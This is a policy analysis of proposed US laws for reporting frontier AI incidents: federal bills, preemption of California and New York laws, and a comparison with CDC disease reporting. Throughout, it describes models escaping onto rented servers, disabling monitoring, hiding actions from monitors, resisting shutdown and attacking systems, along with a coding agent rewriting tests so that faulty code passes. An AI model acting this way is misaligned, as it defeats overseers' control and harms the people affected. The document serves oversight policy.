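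The three categories about abilities require a developer to report what a model can do, even if nothing has gone wrong, so a company might have to file a report for almost every powerful new model. Commerce would probably like to have this information, but a duty officer looking for a report of an escaped model shouldn't have to search through test results. Commerce could solve this with separate forms and different deadlines, since the bill lets it shorten the seven-day limit.

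*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, argues that the United States has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". Moran expects Commerce to consult developers on the thresholds so that the rules don't burden the industry unnecessarily, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill gives Commerce 180 days to decide which models and companies to cover, and nobody has to report until it does. Commerce could take much longer than that, since the CIRCIA rule is more than a year past its statutory deadline.

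Developers would get strong legal protection for what they report. No one could use a report, or a document created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case. Federal, state and local governments couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still use it to respond to the danger.

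A victim of an escaped model might object that this protects the company most at fault. Under the bill, liability remains if someone can prove it from information obtained independently, such as the developer's logs. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which followed a subpoena, suggests this can work for a state with investigators, but an individual victim might find it much harder to learn what to ask for.

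Commerce could demand records, summon witnesses and investigate possible violations of the reporting law, but it couldn't order a company to shut a model down. The Secretary "may" share reports with law enforcement and intelligence agencies, much as Cal OES may today, but must tell ten leaders and committee chairs in Congress about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm within 48 hours of receiving it. For example, Commerce would have to tell the Speaker of the House about a dangerous escape but wouldn't have to tell the FBI.

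### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill would give the recipient the strongest powers but allow developers the most time to report. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. If Homeland Security determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the developer to do any of these things, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The department could then inspect the developer to check that it had complied, and fine it up to $20 million a day if it hadn't.

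Homeland Security could act much sooner than Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act. It could act if a model resisted a lawful shutdown instruction or hid what it was doing from a monitor, without having to show that anyone was likely to die.

The developer would have 15 days to report the incident, as in California, but would face no shorter deadline for emergencies. Such a slow deadline makes little sense alongside a power to order an immediate shutdown. CISA might learn about an escape from the news before the report was due, as it presumably did in July.

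The bill defines a covered incident to include a model pursuing any goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, this could cover a coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes. But the definition excludes the theft of model weights by people and anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It would probably cover help with a biological weapon only after enough people had died.

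The testing exclusion could defeat much of the bill's purpose. Lieu said in August that Congress should pass it in 2026 because models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). The attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed that summer all began in cybersecurity tests. The government could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test, and that seems the better reading, but it would be safer for the bill to say so.

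The bill gives CISA 90 days to write the reporting rule and refine the definitions. That deadline is very ambitious for an agency that has spent more than four years on CIRCIA and is still rebuilding its workforce.

Safety groups have responded more favorably to this bill than to Obernolte and Trahan's draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "commonsense safeguard" in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). He had opposed the earlier draft because it would override state laws, which this bill would not do. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network answered the worry that shutdown powers would slow the industry by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). He argues that customers will trust a system with more important work if they know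 someone can stop it. That's plausible, though a hospital that depended on the model would also want to know what would happen to its patients during a shutdown. The bill directs Homeland Security to consider such disruptions when it writes the rules.

If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, it would have to reconcile them. The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That could stop Homeland Security from restricting models in the most serious cases.

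The FRONTIER Act could also prevent a repeat of June 2026, when Commerce put export controls on two Anthropic models. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. The order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as Roll Call reported. Under the act, Commerce would have to explain in writing why the risk was catastrophic and imminent, and the company could ask for a hearing.

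### Bills that would rely on voluntary reports or testing

Warner's bill would require NIST to create a confidential channel for reporting AI safety and security incidents within a year, in coordination with CISA. NIST would also run a public database that usually leaves out the names of those affected. Nobody would have to report an incident, so a company could hide one. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to register it with NIST and give the NSA access to it at least 21 days in advance. That access might reveal a weakness in the model, but not whether the model had escaped during training.

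Warner's bill has one advantage for the states. Its channel would be open to companies and to "public sector organizations," which should include Cal OES and DFS, and anything they shared through it would be exempt from FOIA. A state office that forwarded a report would therefore have a named federal recipient and a firm promise of confidentiality, neither of which it has now. The mandatory House bills contain nothing as clear for state offices.

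The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9333, is similar. It would have NIST consult CISA and set up a voluntary program and a national database for AI vulnerabilities and failures, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The database could help engineers notice that several companies have had the same problem, but it would be of little use on the first day of an emergency.

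Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) take a different approach in their 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which would set up an Energy Department program to evaluate advanced AI systems. The department would update Congress every year, but the bill would not create a standing incident reporting system, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told lawmakers that testing before release "is not enough" and should be paired with reports of what goes wrong afterwards. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing, which supports Ho's view.

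In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, arguing that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the threat to computer systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Energy Department could be a good place to test a model because it employs experts on nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. But without a duty to report, the department might not learn that a model it tested had later escaped.

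Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also emphasized testing. In July, she cited the Hugging Face attack in arguing that the National Laboratories and other federal experts should lead it (Senate Commerce Committee). She released a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks in the fall, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Talks among Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune don't appear to have produced a public text on incident reporting.

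### The March example under the three House bills

Suppose one of the House bills were in force on 1 March 2027, when the developer in the earlier example finds copies of its model on rented servers in three states. The model has also disabled its monitoring, so each of the three bills would probably require a report.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would receive the report by 4 March. Moran's bill would give the developer until 8 March, or less time if Commerce's rules treated the escape as an ongoing danger. Under the kill switch bill, Homeland Security might not receive the report until 16 March. These dates assume that the developer accepts on the first day that it has a reportable incident, which it might not do.

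Commerce or Homeland Security could then order the developer to stop using the model on its own systems, if the bill's conditions for an order were met, but that wouldn't remove the copies. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, which probably doesn't include a hosting company that rented out a server in the ordinary way. A kill switch order binds only the developer. Someone would still have to persuade the hosting companies to disconnect the machines, or get a warrant.

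So even a recipient with shutdown powers would need to pass this report on. Moran's bill clearly allows that. The FRONTIER Act has no clause on sharing incident reports with other federal agencies, and its need-to-know rule leaves some doubt about whether an FBI agent qualifies. The kill switch bill doesn't address sharing either. An official at Commerce or CISA would probably call the FBI on the first day anyway, but Congress could remove the uncertainty by copying CIRCIA's rule that CISA must share reports with other appropriate agencies within 24 hours.

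Reports that developers had already made to the states would not automatically reach the federal recipient under any of these bills. Under Moran's or Lieu's bill, a developer would file separately with the state and federal governments, and each state office could still choose whether to forward its copy. California might accept the federal reporting rules in place of its own, which would save the developer some work.

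The FRONTIER Act would largely reverse the flow of information. Developers would report to Commerce, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue over violations. Cal OES and the DFS office wouldn't qualify, because neither is an attorney general. California's emergency managers could know less about an escaped model than they would under SB 53, unless the Attorney General's office told them.

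### After the November 2026 elections

House leaders had shown little interest in acting before the election. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess, Solender reported. President Trump was even more dismissive. LaCasse called the chance of an AI safety law before the election remote.

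Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by noon on 3 January will expire, including all the bills described here. Members can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it will get a new number and start again in committee.

Congress might be able to pass a reporting duty sooner by adding it to the annual defense authorization bill, which normally passes in December. Industry groups have already asked lawmakers to use that bill to renew the 2015 cyber information-sharing law. There's no public sign that negotiators have added an AI incident reporting duty to the bill.

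In the new Congress, Democrats will chair every committee that would handle these proposals, including House Energy and Commerce, where the FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill have been pending. Cantwell, who is next in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, said in March that she was "committed" to developing a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). Maggie Hassan is likely to chair Senate Homeland Security, which would be well suited to handle a bill that gives CISA new powers. Lieu has privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI in the House.

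Democratic control doesn't guarantee a law. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, and therefore Republican support, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The FRONTIER Act had equal numbers of sponsors from each party, but safety groups strongly oppose its clause overriding state laws, and many Democrats may share their concerns. A shorter bill that did little more than require incident reports might have a better chance. Trump opposes broad AI regulation, but since October the leaders of his task force have told companies that incident notification is "not optional".

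## What would overriding state law do to a federal channel?

If Congress overrode the state reporting duties before a federal agency was ready to receive reports, developers would have no legal duty to report most AI incidents to any government. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, could create this gap for up to six months. No attempt at preemption (overriding state law with federal law) has yet removed a state reporting duty. California's duty is in force, and on 10 November New York opened a portal for large developers to register before its law takes effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

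### The attempts since 2025

Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can normally displace a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the executive branch has made most of the attempts to do so since December 2025, without a new statute authorizing any of them.

| Attempt | Effect on state reporting duties | Position in early December 2026 |
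|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium in a House budget bill, May 2025 | States could not have enforced them. No federal duty in return | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None directly. Threatens lawsuits and loss of funds | In force |
| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | None. Asks Congress to override state rules on AI development | A recommendation |
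| Great American AI Act, discussion draft, June 2026 | Overrides them for three years. Reports go to the Commerce Department's testing center | Never introduced |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Probably none | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ends them with no time limit. Reports go to Commerce | In committee, lapses on 3 January |
| Representative Lori Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Keeps those that protect more than the federal rule | A proposal |

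The moratorium was proposed before SB 53 passed. If it had become law, California could still have passed SB 53 but could not have enforced its reporting duty until 2035. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and supporters failed again in December 2025 when they tried to attach a similar measure to the defense bill.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A state might therefore lose money for keeping a reporting duty, but the duty would remain valid. The law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to assume that the California and New York requirements remained fully in force. The threat evidently didn't deter New York, where Governor Hochul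 signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. There is no public sign that the FCC has adopted one. Its authority to do so is doubtful, because Congress created it to regulate communications.

### Lawsuits against state AI laws

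Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026, and on 24 April the Justice Department moved to join a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's 2024 AI Act. That law mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems, and it was the only state law the executive order had named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled. The state had already postponed the original, so the litigation may not have been the only reason. Still, a state could drop a reporting duty under similar pressure without losing in court.

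xAI argued that Colorado's law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Most of these arguments look weaker against an incident report. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. An SB 53 report is a confidential, factual account of an event, which is easier to defend. The commerce argument became harder after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

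Vagueness is probably the best argument against SB 53's reporting duty. A developer could reasonably struggle to decide whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Even if a court found this wording too vague, it might strike out only the deception item and leave the other three.

The FTC's proposed statement is less of a threat. It would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where the law "conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". There is no federal scheme for AI incident reports, so it's hard to see what SB 53's reporting duty would conflict with. The privacy group EPIC also argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

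### What the bills would take away

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call noted that it did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. An overridden law normally stays on the books, so the state duties could have taken effect again after three years. The testing center's authority would also have ended after three years, leaving the country roughly where it is now.

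The override in the FRONTIER Act has no end date. Section 9, which the U.S. House of Representatives received with the rest of the bill in July, would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. California could argue that SB 53 isn't new because it has been in force since January 2026. But the sponsors say in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and a ban on "enforcing" laws makes most sense if it covers existing ones.

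The bill would block some state reporting requirements without creating federal ones in their place. Its own reporting duty covers four kinds of critical safety incident at developers above the computing threshold. The override covers state requirements for reports by AI developers of any size about any "material failure of a safety mitigation" and other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm. If a model tried to copy out its weights and failed only because a server was down, the developer might not have to tell Commerce, and California could not pass a law requiring it to tell Cal OES.

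A more urgent problem is that the override would apply as soon as the bill became law, but Commerce would have 180 days to open its reporting system. If a new Congress passed the same text on 1 February 2027, Commerce would have until 31 July. Until the system opened, states couldn't enforce their own reporting requirements, and companies would have no working system for the reports federal law required within 72 hours. Only the separate duty to call law enforcement within 24 hours about an imminent danger to life would clearly operate. Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence that delays the override until the reporting system opens.

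State attorneys general might wait even longer. They could opt in to receive copies "pursuant to the regulations" of the new Under Secretary, but under the bill the Under Secretary only "may" write those regulations and has no deadline. An official who wasn't interested in sharing reports could leave the regulations unwritten.

Some state powers would survive. The bill preserves generally applicable laws, so California could probably continue its suit accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The override concerns reporting "by a developer", so SB 53's protection for employees who take concerns to the Attorney General would probably survive too.

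Trahan's proposal of 19 November would override state laws weaker than the federal bill but keep those that protect more, according to Broadband Breakfast. Nobody has settled who would compare them. California's 15-day deadline is slower than the bill's 72 hours, and both states count weight theft only if someone is hurt, so their current reporting duties might be overridden. California could make its duties more likely to survive by widening its definition beyond the federal one, as its officials have already proposed in part.

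### The substitution clauses in the state laws

California and New York have each provided a way to give up their own reporting rules voluntarily. California's clause, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute. This designated federal standard has to meet two conditions:

1. It imposes or states standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.
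2. Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

A developer then declares to Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard. As long as it follows that standard, it complies with California's reporting rules, even if the standard doesn't require it to send California anything. If it violates the federal standard, it also violates SB 53, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions.

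Under New York's version, the state would still get a copy of each federal report, so it would lose only its separate rules. California's version would save developers slightly more work, but Cal OES might have to rely on news coverage to find out about incidents such as an escaped model.

There is no public sign that either state has designated a federal standard. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would probably qualify in California, because it covers the same four kinds of incident as the state's law, with a shorter deadline and fewer conditions. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would probably qualify too, once Commerce had applied it to the main developers. Lieu's kill switch bill is less likely to qualify, because it excludes thefts of model weights by people.

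A designation is also easier to undo than a federal override. If Commerce later narrowed its rules, Cal OES would have to withdraw the designation, and California's own duty would apply again. But the conditions for designation concern only the text of the federal standard, so the standard could still qualify even if the agency left every report unread. In that case, Cal OES would have to rely on its general discretion to repeal its own regulation.

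### Could the October guidance qualify?

California's clause expressly allows "guidance documents", so the guidance on control incidents that three federal agencies published in October 2026 has an acceptable form. Being voluntary doesn't necessarily disqualify it. The clause accepts a document that "states" standards as well as one that imposes them, and state law would require any developer that chose the guidance to follow it.

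It probably doesn't cover enough, because control incidents don't include outsiders stealing weights or a model helping a terrorist who asks it to. SB 53 covers both if the harm is serious enough. Cal OES would also need to be satisfied that a company following the advice to notify the government would do so about as quickly as SB 53 requires.

Cal OES could try designating the guidance together with CIRCIA's final rule, which will probably cover most thefts of model weights. The clause permits "one or more" federal documents, but it is unclear whether several can meet the conditions jointly. Even if they can, neither document would clearly require a report about help with a biological weapon, and CIRCIA's purpose is general cybersecurity, not catastrophic risk from AI. A federal agency could fix this more easily than a court, by publishing a short supplement that covers the missing incidents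 and sets a deadline.

### One incident under four outcomes

In the March 2027 example, the developer finds the copies of its model on 1 March and sees one interfering with a hospital on 7 March. The table assumes that any federal duty has the FRONTIER Act's deadlines and that Commerce's reporting system is already open.

| Outcome | DFS | Cal OES | Federal agencies | The hospital emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
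| State duties stay, with no federal duty | Report by 4 March | Report by 16 March | No deadline. They hear if a state or the developer chooses to tell them | An appropriate authority by 8 March, perhaps only local police |
| State duties end and nothing replaces them | No report due | No report due | They hear if the developer chooses to tell them | No AI law requires a call |
| A federal duty replaces the state duties | No report due | No report due | Commerce by 4 March | Law enforcement by 8 March |
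| A federal duty joins the state duties | Report by 4 March | Report by 16 March, or none if California has accepted the federal rule | Commerce by 4 March | Law enforcement by 8 March |

If **only the state duties apply**, in the best case DFS reads the report on 4 March and calls the FBI that afternoon, and agents ask the hosting companies to suspend the accounts before the hospital is affected. In the worst case, DFS files the report away and the FBI learns nothing until the hospital calls.

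If **nobody has a duty to report**, a responsible developer would probably still call the Super Intelligence Force or the FBI. A less responsible one could first try to clean up the copies itself. The hospital might then be the first to contact the authorities, on or after 7 March, without knowing whose model was in its systems. For several days after the attack on Hugging Face, law enforcement also did not know whose model was involved. CIRCIA or the securities rules might require some report if they applied, but the state laws' ordinary deadline and 24-hour emergency rule would both be gone.

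When a federal duty replaces the state ones, Commerce knows about the incident by 4 March, but what happens next depends on its staff. If they don't call the FBI, no other office would have the report, except perhaps that of an attorney general who had opted in. The bill doesn't say how soon the attorney general would get a copy. Cal OES and DFS would know only what that attorney general told them.

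With both duties in place, the developer has to file at least twice in the first three days, while its engineers are trying to find the copies. The advantage is that either DFS or Commerce can call the FBI if the other hasn't. But three offices might call the same hosting company with different requests, so they would have to agree in advance on who makes that call.

### One national rule, or state duties as well?

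DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an op-ed by Obernolte and Trahan arguing for a national rule: "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines." An escaped model can reach ten states within hours, and only federal investigators can follow it. Each state report takes time from people who are also trying to contain the model, and creates another document describing how a laboratory's defenses failed. Three states' rules are manageable, but thirty with different definitions might not be. The Justice Department's memo creating the litigation task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes Trump's warning about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

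That future is possible, but the burden is small now because New York's law closely tracks California's in many respects, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found. A developer can adapt one short statement for both. California and New York have also offered to accept a good federal rule, so Congress could remove most of the duplication without an override. Congress couldn't guarantee that result, because the offers are discretionary and other states might not make similar ones.

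Supporters of state duties can reply that a federal channel might deteriorate even if Congress leaves the law unchanged. A Commerce Secretary could understaff the office, or the White House could discourage it from pursuing a favored company. Federal AI offices can also be unstable, as the testing center was in 2026, when it had three leaders. A second recipient would protect against these problems. States can also adapt sooner. California proposed a broader definition of reportable incidents within months of the summer's attacks. Roll Call reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling".

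The value of state duties as insurance depends on the state office that receives the reports. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below its threshold, and neither it nor DFS has to forward anything. California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws that the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. These are fair criticisms, but they are better reasons to improve the state duties than to abolish them. A state official who can receive a report and call the FBI costs very little, and in the March example one call could save several days. It seems better to keep the state duties at least until a federal office has shown that it can handle reports, and then let the substitution clauses remove the duplication.

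### How the fight delays a federal channel, and how it could create one

Congress could pass a reporting duty without affecting state law, as Moran's and Lieu's bills would. But a company that wants relief from state rules has little reason to support such a bill, because agreeing to report incidents is one of the few things it can offer in return for an override. Legislators who want an override have the same incentive to keep the two in one bill. The reporting duty then has to wait until Congress settles the much harder argument over state law.

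This happened to the June draft. Its incident reporting rules were fairly uncontroversial, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That week, Carson's group had begun running ads in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good as written.

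The dispute probably also discourages officials from preparing. Cal OES has less reason to negotiate a forwarding agreement with the FBI if Congress might soon end its role, and Commerce has little reason to build a reporting system before Congress tells it to run one. There's no direct evidence that either office has held back for this reason, but holding back would be sensible for an office with a small staff.

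State laws have made a federal duty more likely. Companies have a reason to support one if it frees them from state reporting rules, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had a state definition to copy. Even the December 2025 order, which aimed to weaken state laws, directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting standard.

Supporters of an override have also had to offer more over time. In 2025 they proposed blocking state enforcement for ten years and offered no federal reporting duty in exchange. The Obernolte and Trahan proposals of 2026 all included a reporting duty, and successive versions narrowed the override, although the July bill removed the override's time limit.

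The House will have a Democratic majority in January, which should help Trahan's November version. But under that version, a company could still face one federal rule and several stricter state ones, which is much of what the industry hoped to avoid. If companies and Republican senators lose interest in the bill for that reason, the reporting duty could stall with it.

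## How do state disease reports reach federal responders, and would that work for AI?

State health departments send the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports of dangerous diseases every week, although no general federal law requires it. California and New York could copy part of this arrangement for AI incidents without waiting for Congress, because their laws already let them send reports to federal agencies. They would gain a telephone number to call and an agreed deadline for calling. But they couldn't create a federal agency like CDC to receive the reports, and even with CDC, disease reporting has often been slow and incomplete.

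### Mandatory for doctors, voluntary for states

Disease reports reach CDC in two stages, according to its *How We Conduct Case Surveillance*. State law requires doctors, hospitals and laboratories to report cases to the state or local health department, which then voluntarily notifies CDC. CDC can ask for data but has no general legal power to demand it from states or hospitals, according to its *Public Health Data Authority*.

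The states largely decide what to send. Their epidemiologists belong to the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), which receives CDC funding. A member proposes a condition for the national list and a standard definition of a case. Experts review the proposal, and state and local health departments vote on it at the council's annual conference. The list has about 120 conditions, according to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* (2025).

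Listing a condition nationally expresses a consensus that every state should make it reportable under its own law and send the cases to CDC, but it doesn't bind any state. When children's deaths from COVID-19 were added to the list for 2026, *2026 changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* (McIntyre, 2026) told states how to request an exception if their own law didn't cover those deaths. Even so, all 50 states send CDC automated data every week on at least one condition.

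By 1912, the states had agreed to report five diseases to the Surgeon General immediately by telegraph and ten monthly by letter. The current tiers of reporting speed come from CDC (2026).

| Tier | What the state does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely urgent | Phones CDC's Emergency Operations Center within 4 hours, then sends an electronic notice by the next business day | Smallpox, suspected deliberate release of plague |
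| Urgent | Phones the same center within 24 hours, then sends an electronic notice in the next regular transmission | Measles, human rabies |
| Routine | Sends an electronic notice in the next reporting cycle | Salmonella, Lyme disease |

The time limit for notification starts when a case meets the notification criteria, so a slow laboratory test can delay the call. For botulism, states should notify CDC before anyone has classified the case as confirmed or probable.

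States remove patients' names and most other identifying details before they send a record. A date of birth or county of residence may remain, and CDC acknowledges that someone could combine such details to identify a patient. Each message must include twelve pieces of information or CDC's system rejects it, but a state can leave everything else blank.

Federal funding sustains disease reporting to CDC. All 60 participating jurisdictions, including New York City, Washington, D.C., and several Pacific islands, receive grants through a CDC program for epidemiology and laboratories. They spend part of the money on electronic reporting systems. About 90 percent of notifications now reach CDC as automated messages, according to an April 2026 CDC notice. Once a state has built such a system, sending another case report costs almost nothing.

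### From a doctor's suspicion to the FBI

Suppose a hospital doctor suspects that a patient has inhaled anthrax, and nobody knows where it came from. Several people then have to act:

1. The doctor calls the health department, as state law requires. Maine's rules, for example, demand an immediate report of anthrax (*Notifiable Diseases and Conditions*).
2. A sample goes to the Laboratory Response Network, which the FBI, CDC and an association of public laboratories set up to test for dangerous agents. A laboratory that identifies the anthrax bacterium must immediately tell CDC or the Agriculture Department, under a federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw.
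3. The state health department phones CDC's operations center within four hours of the case meeting the criteria. This call is voluntary.
4. The health department also calls the FBI. Each of the FBI's 56 field offices has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, according to the FBI and CDC's *Joint Criminal and Epidemiological Investigations Handbook* (2015). The two sides judge together whether someone might have caused the infection deliberately.
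5. State and local officials run the health response under state law and can ask CDC for help. If the exposure looks intentional, the FBI leads the criminal investigation, as CDC's *Forensic Epidemiology Case Study II* describes.

The laboratory's duty in the second step is an exception to voluntary notice. The federal government puts this duty directly on the laboratory for the germs most useful to a terrorist, and the laboratory must also report Ebola and smallpox viruses immediately, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. This exception weakens the argument that disease reporting proves a voluntary system is enough for AI.

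A real case followed much the same route in 2001. A 63-year-old photo editor entered a Florida hospital on 2 October with fever and confusion. *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism* (Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey, 2002) recounts that Larry Bush, an infectious disease doctor, promptly alerted the county health director, Jean Malecki. The state laboratory confirmed anthrax on 4 October. By 6 October, federal, state and local investigators had found that someone had deliberately contaminated the patient's workplace with spores.

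The patient died three days after admission. A coworker, whose doctor had reported his illness on 4 October, survived. From 8 October, health officials recommended antibiotics to 1,114 people who had spent time in the building, according to *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002).

Health officials led at first because the infection could have been natural, but they involved law enforcement early. The FBI's role grew after the second suspected case. When a threatening letter containing anthrax reached a Senate office building on 15 October, investigators treated the site as a crime scene and health officials mainly gave technical help (*Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement*). Fast reporting in Florida didn't prevent infections elsewhere. By 20 November, investigators had identified 22 cases,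 five of them fatal (*Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*).

### How many cases get through, and how fast

Ordinary diseases get much less attention than anthrax, and the largest known gaps in reporting occur at the step the law requires, when health care providers report cases to the state. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) compared diagnosis codes at eight large health care systems with the reports the state had received. For 49 of 53 diseases, the state had received reports of fewer than half of the patients. For meningococcal disease, which can kill within a day, it had received reports of about 21 percent of cases.

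Those figures probably make reporting look worse than it was. The codes included nine cases of smallpox, a disease eradicated decades earlier, so some of the "missing" patients never had the disease. When the researchers checked medical records, only 29 percent of the patients coded as having tuberculosis had it. But the codes were over 80 percent accurate for most of the common diseases with simple diagnoses, so bad coding can't explain the whole gap.

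Doctors and laboratories reported about 45 percent of salmonella cases, which a single laboratory test can confirm, but about 3 percent of toxic shock syndrome cases, which require a doctor to match a list of symptoms. This difference is useful to anyone defining an AI incident. SB 53's loosely worded test for a deceptive model is much closer to the symptom list for toxic shock than to the laboratory test for salmonella.

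State reports were also slow to reach the national system. Jajosky and Groseclose (2004), in *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases*, found that in 1999–2001 the median time from a patient falling ill to the case reaching that system was 12 days for meningococcal disease and 40 days for whooping cough. Delays also varied by state. Counting from the laboratory result, the median for meningococcal disease was 2 days in one state and 117 in another. Jajosky and Groseclose concluded that, for most of the diseases they studied, such delays limited the data's usefulness in spotting outbreaks across several states.

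These numbers are old, and they cover routine weekly data, not urgent phone calls. Electronic reporting has probably sped up reporting since. In a small Illinois pilot covering 119 cases of chlamydia and gonorrhea, electronic laboratory reports reached the state a median of four days after the patient's visit (*Automating Case Reporting of Chlamydia and Gonorrhea to Public Health Authorities*). Those four days cover only the first stage, before anything goes to CDC.

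### What COVID-19 exposed

The pandemic overwhelmed the voluntary system when federal officials most needed it. The Congressional Research Service (2020) noted that early case notifications often lacked basic patient details, partly because health departments were struggling with the number of cases. States also counted cases inconsistently because they had no common data standards, according to GAO's *Public Health Emergencies*.

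More hospitals and nursing homes reported data once the federal government required it. In March 2020 CDC asked all hospitals to voluntarily report their available beds and ventilators, and by July about 60 percent were doing so. After the federal agency that runs Medicare made reporting mandatory in September, the figure rose to 100 percent, according to CDC. The share of nursing homes reporting vaccinations rose from 20 to 100 percent after a similar rule in 2021. CDC published these figures to argue for more legal power, so it had a reason to choose striking ones, but the changes are too large to dismiss.

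Much of that power was temporary. CDC's director at the time, Rochelle Walensky, told CBS News that her agency compiled the data but did "not have the authority to collect it". When the public health emergency ended in 2023, the health department lost its express authority to require laboratories to report COVID-19 test results, and hospitals began reporting weekly instead of daily (Digital Health Insights). Walensky repeatedly asked Congress for permanent authority, with little success, according to Roll Call's *CDC moves forward on data sharing without Congress* (2024).

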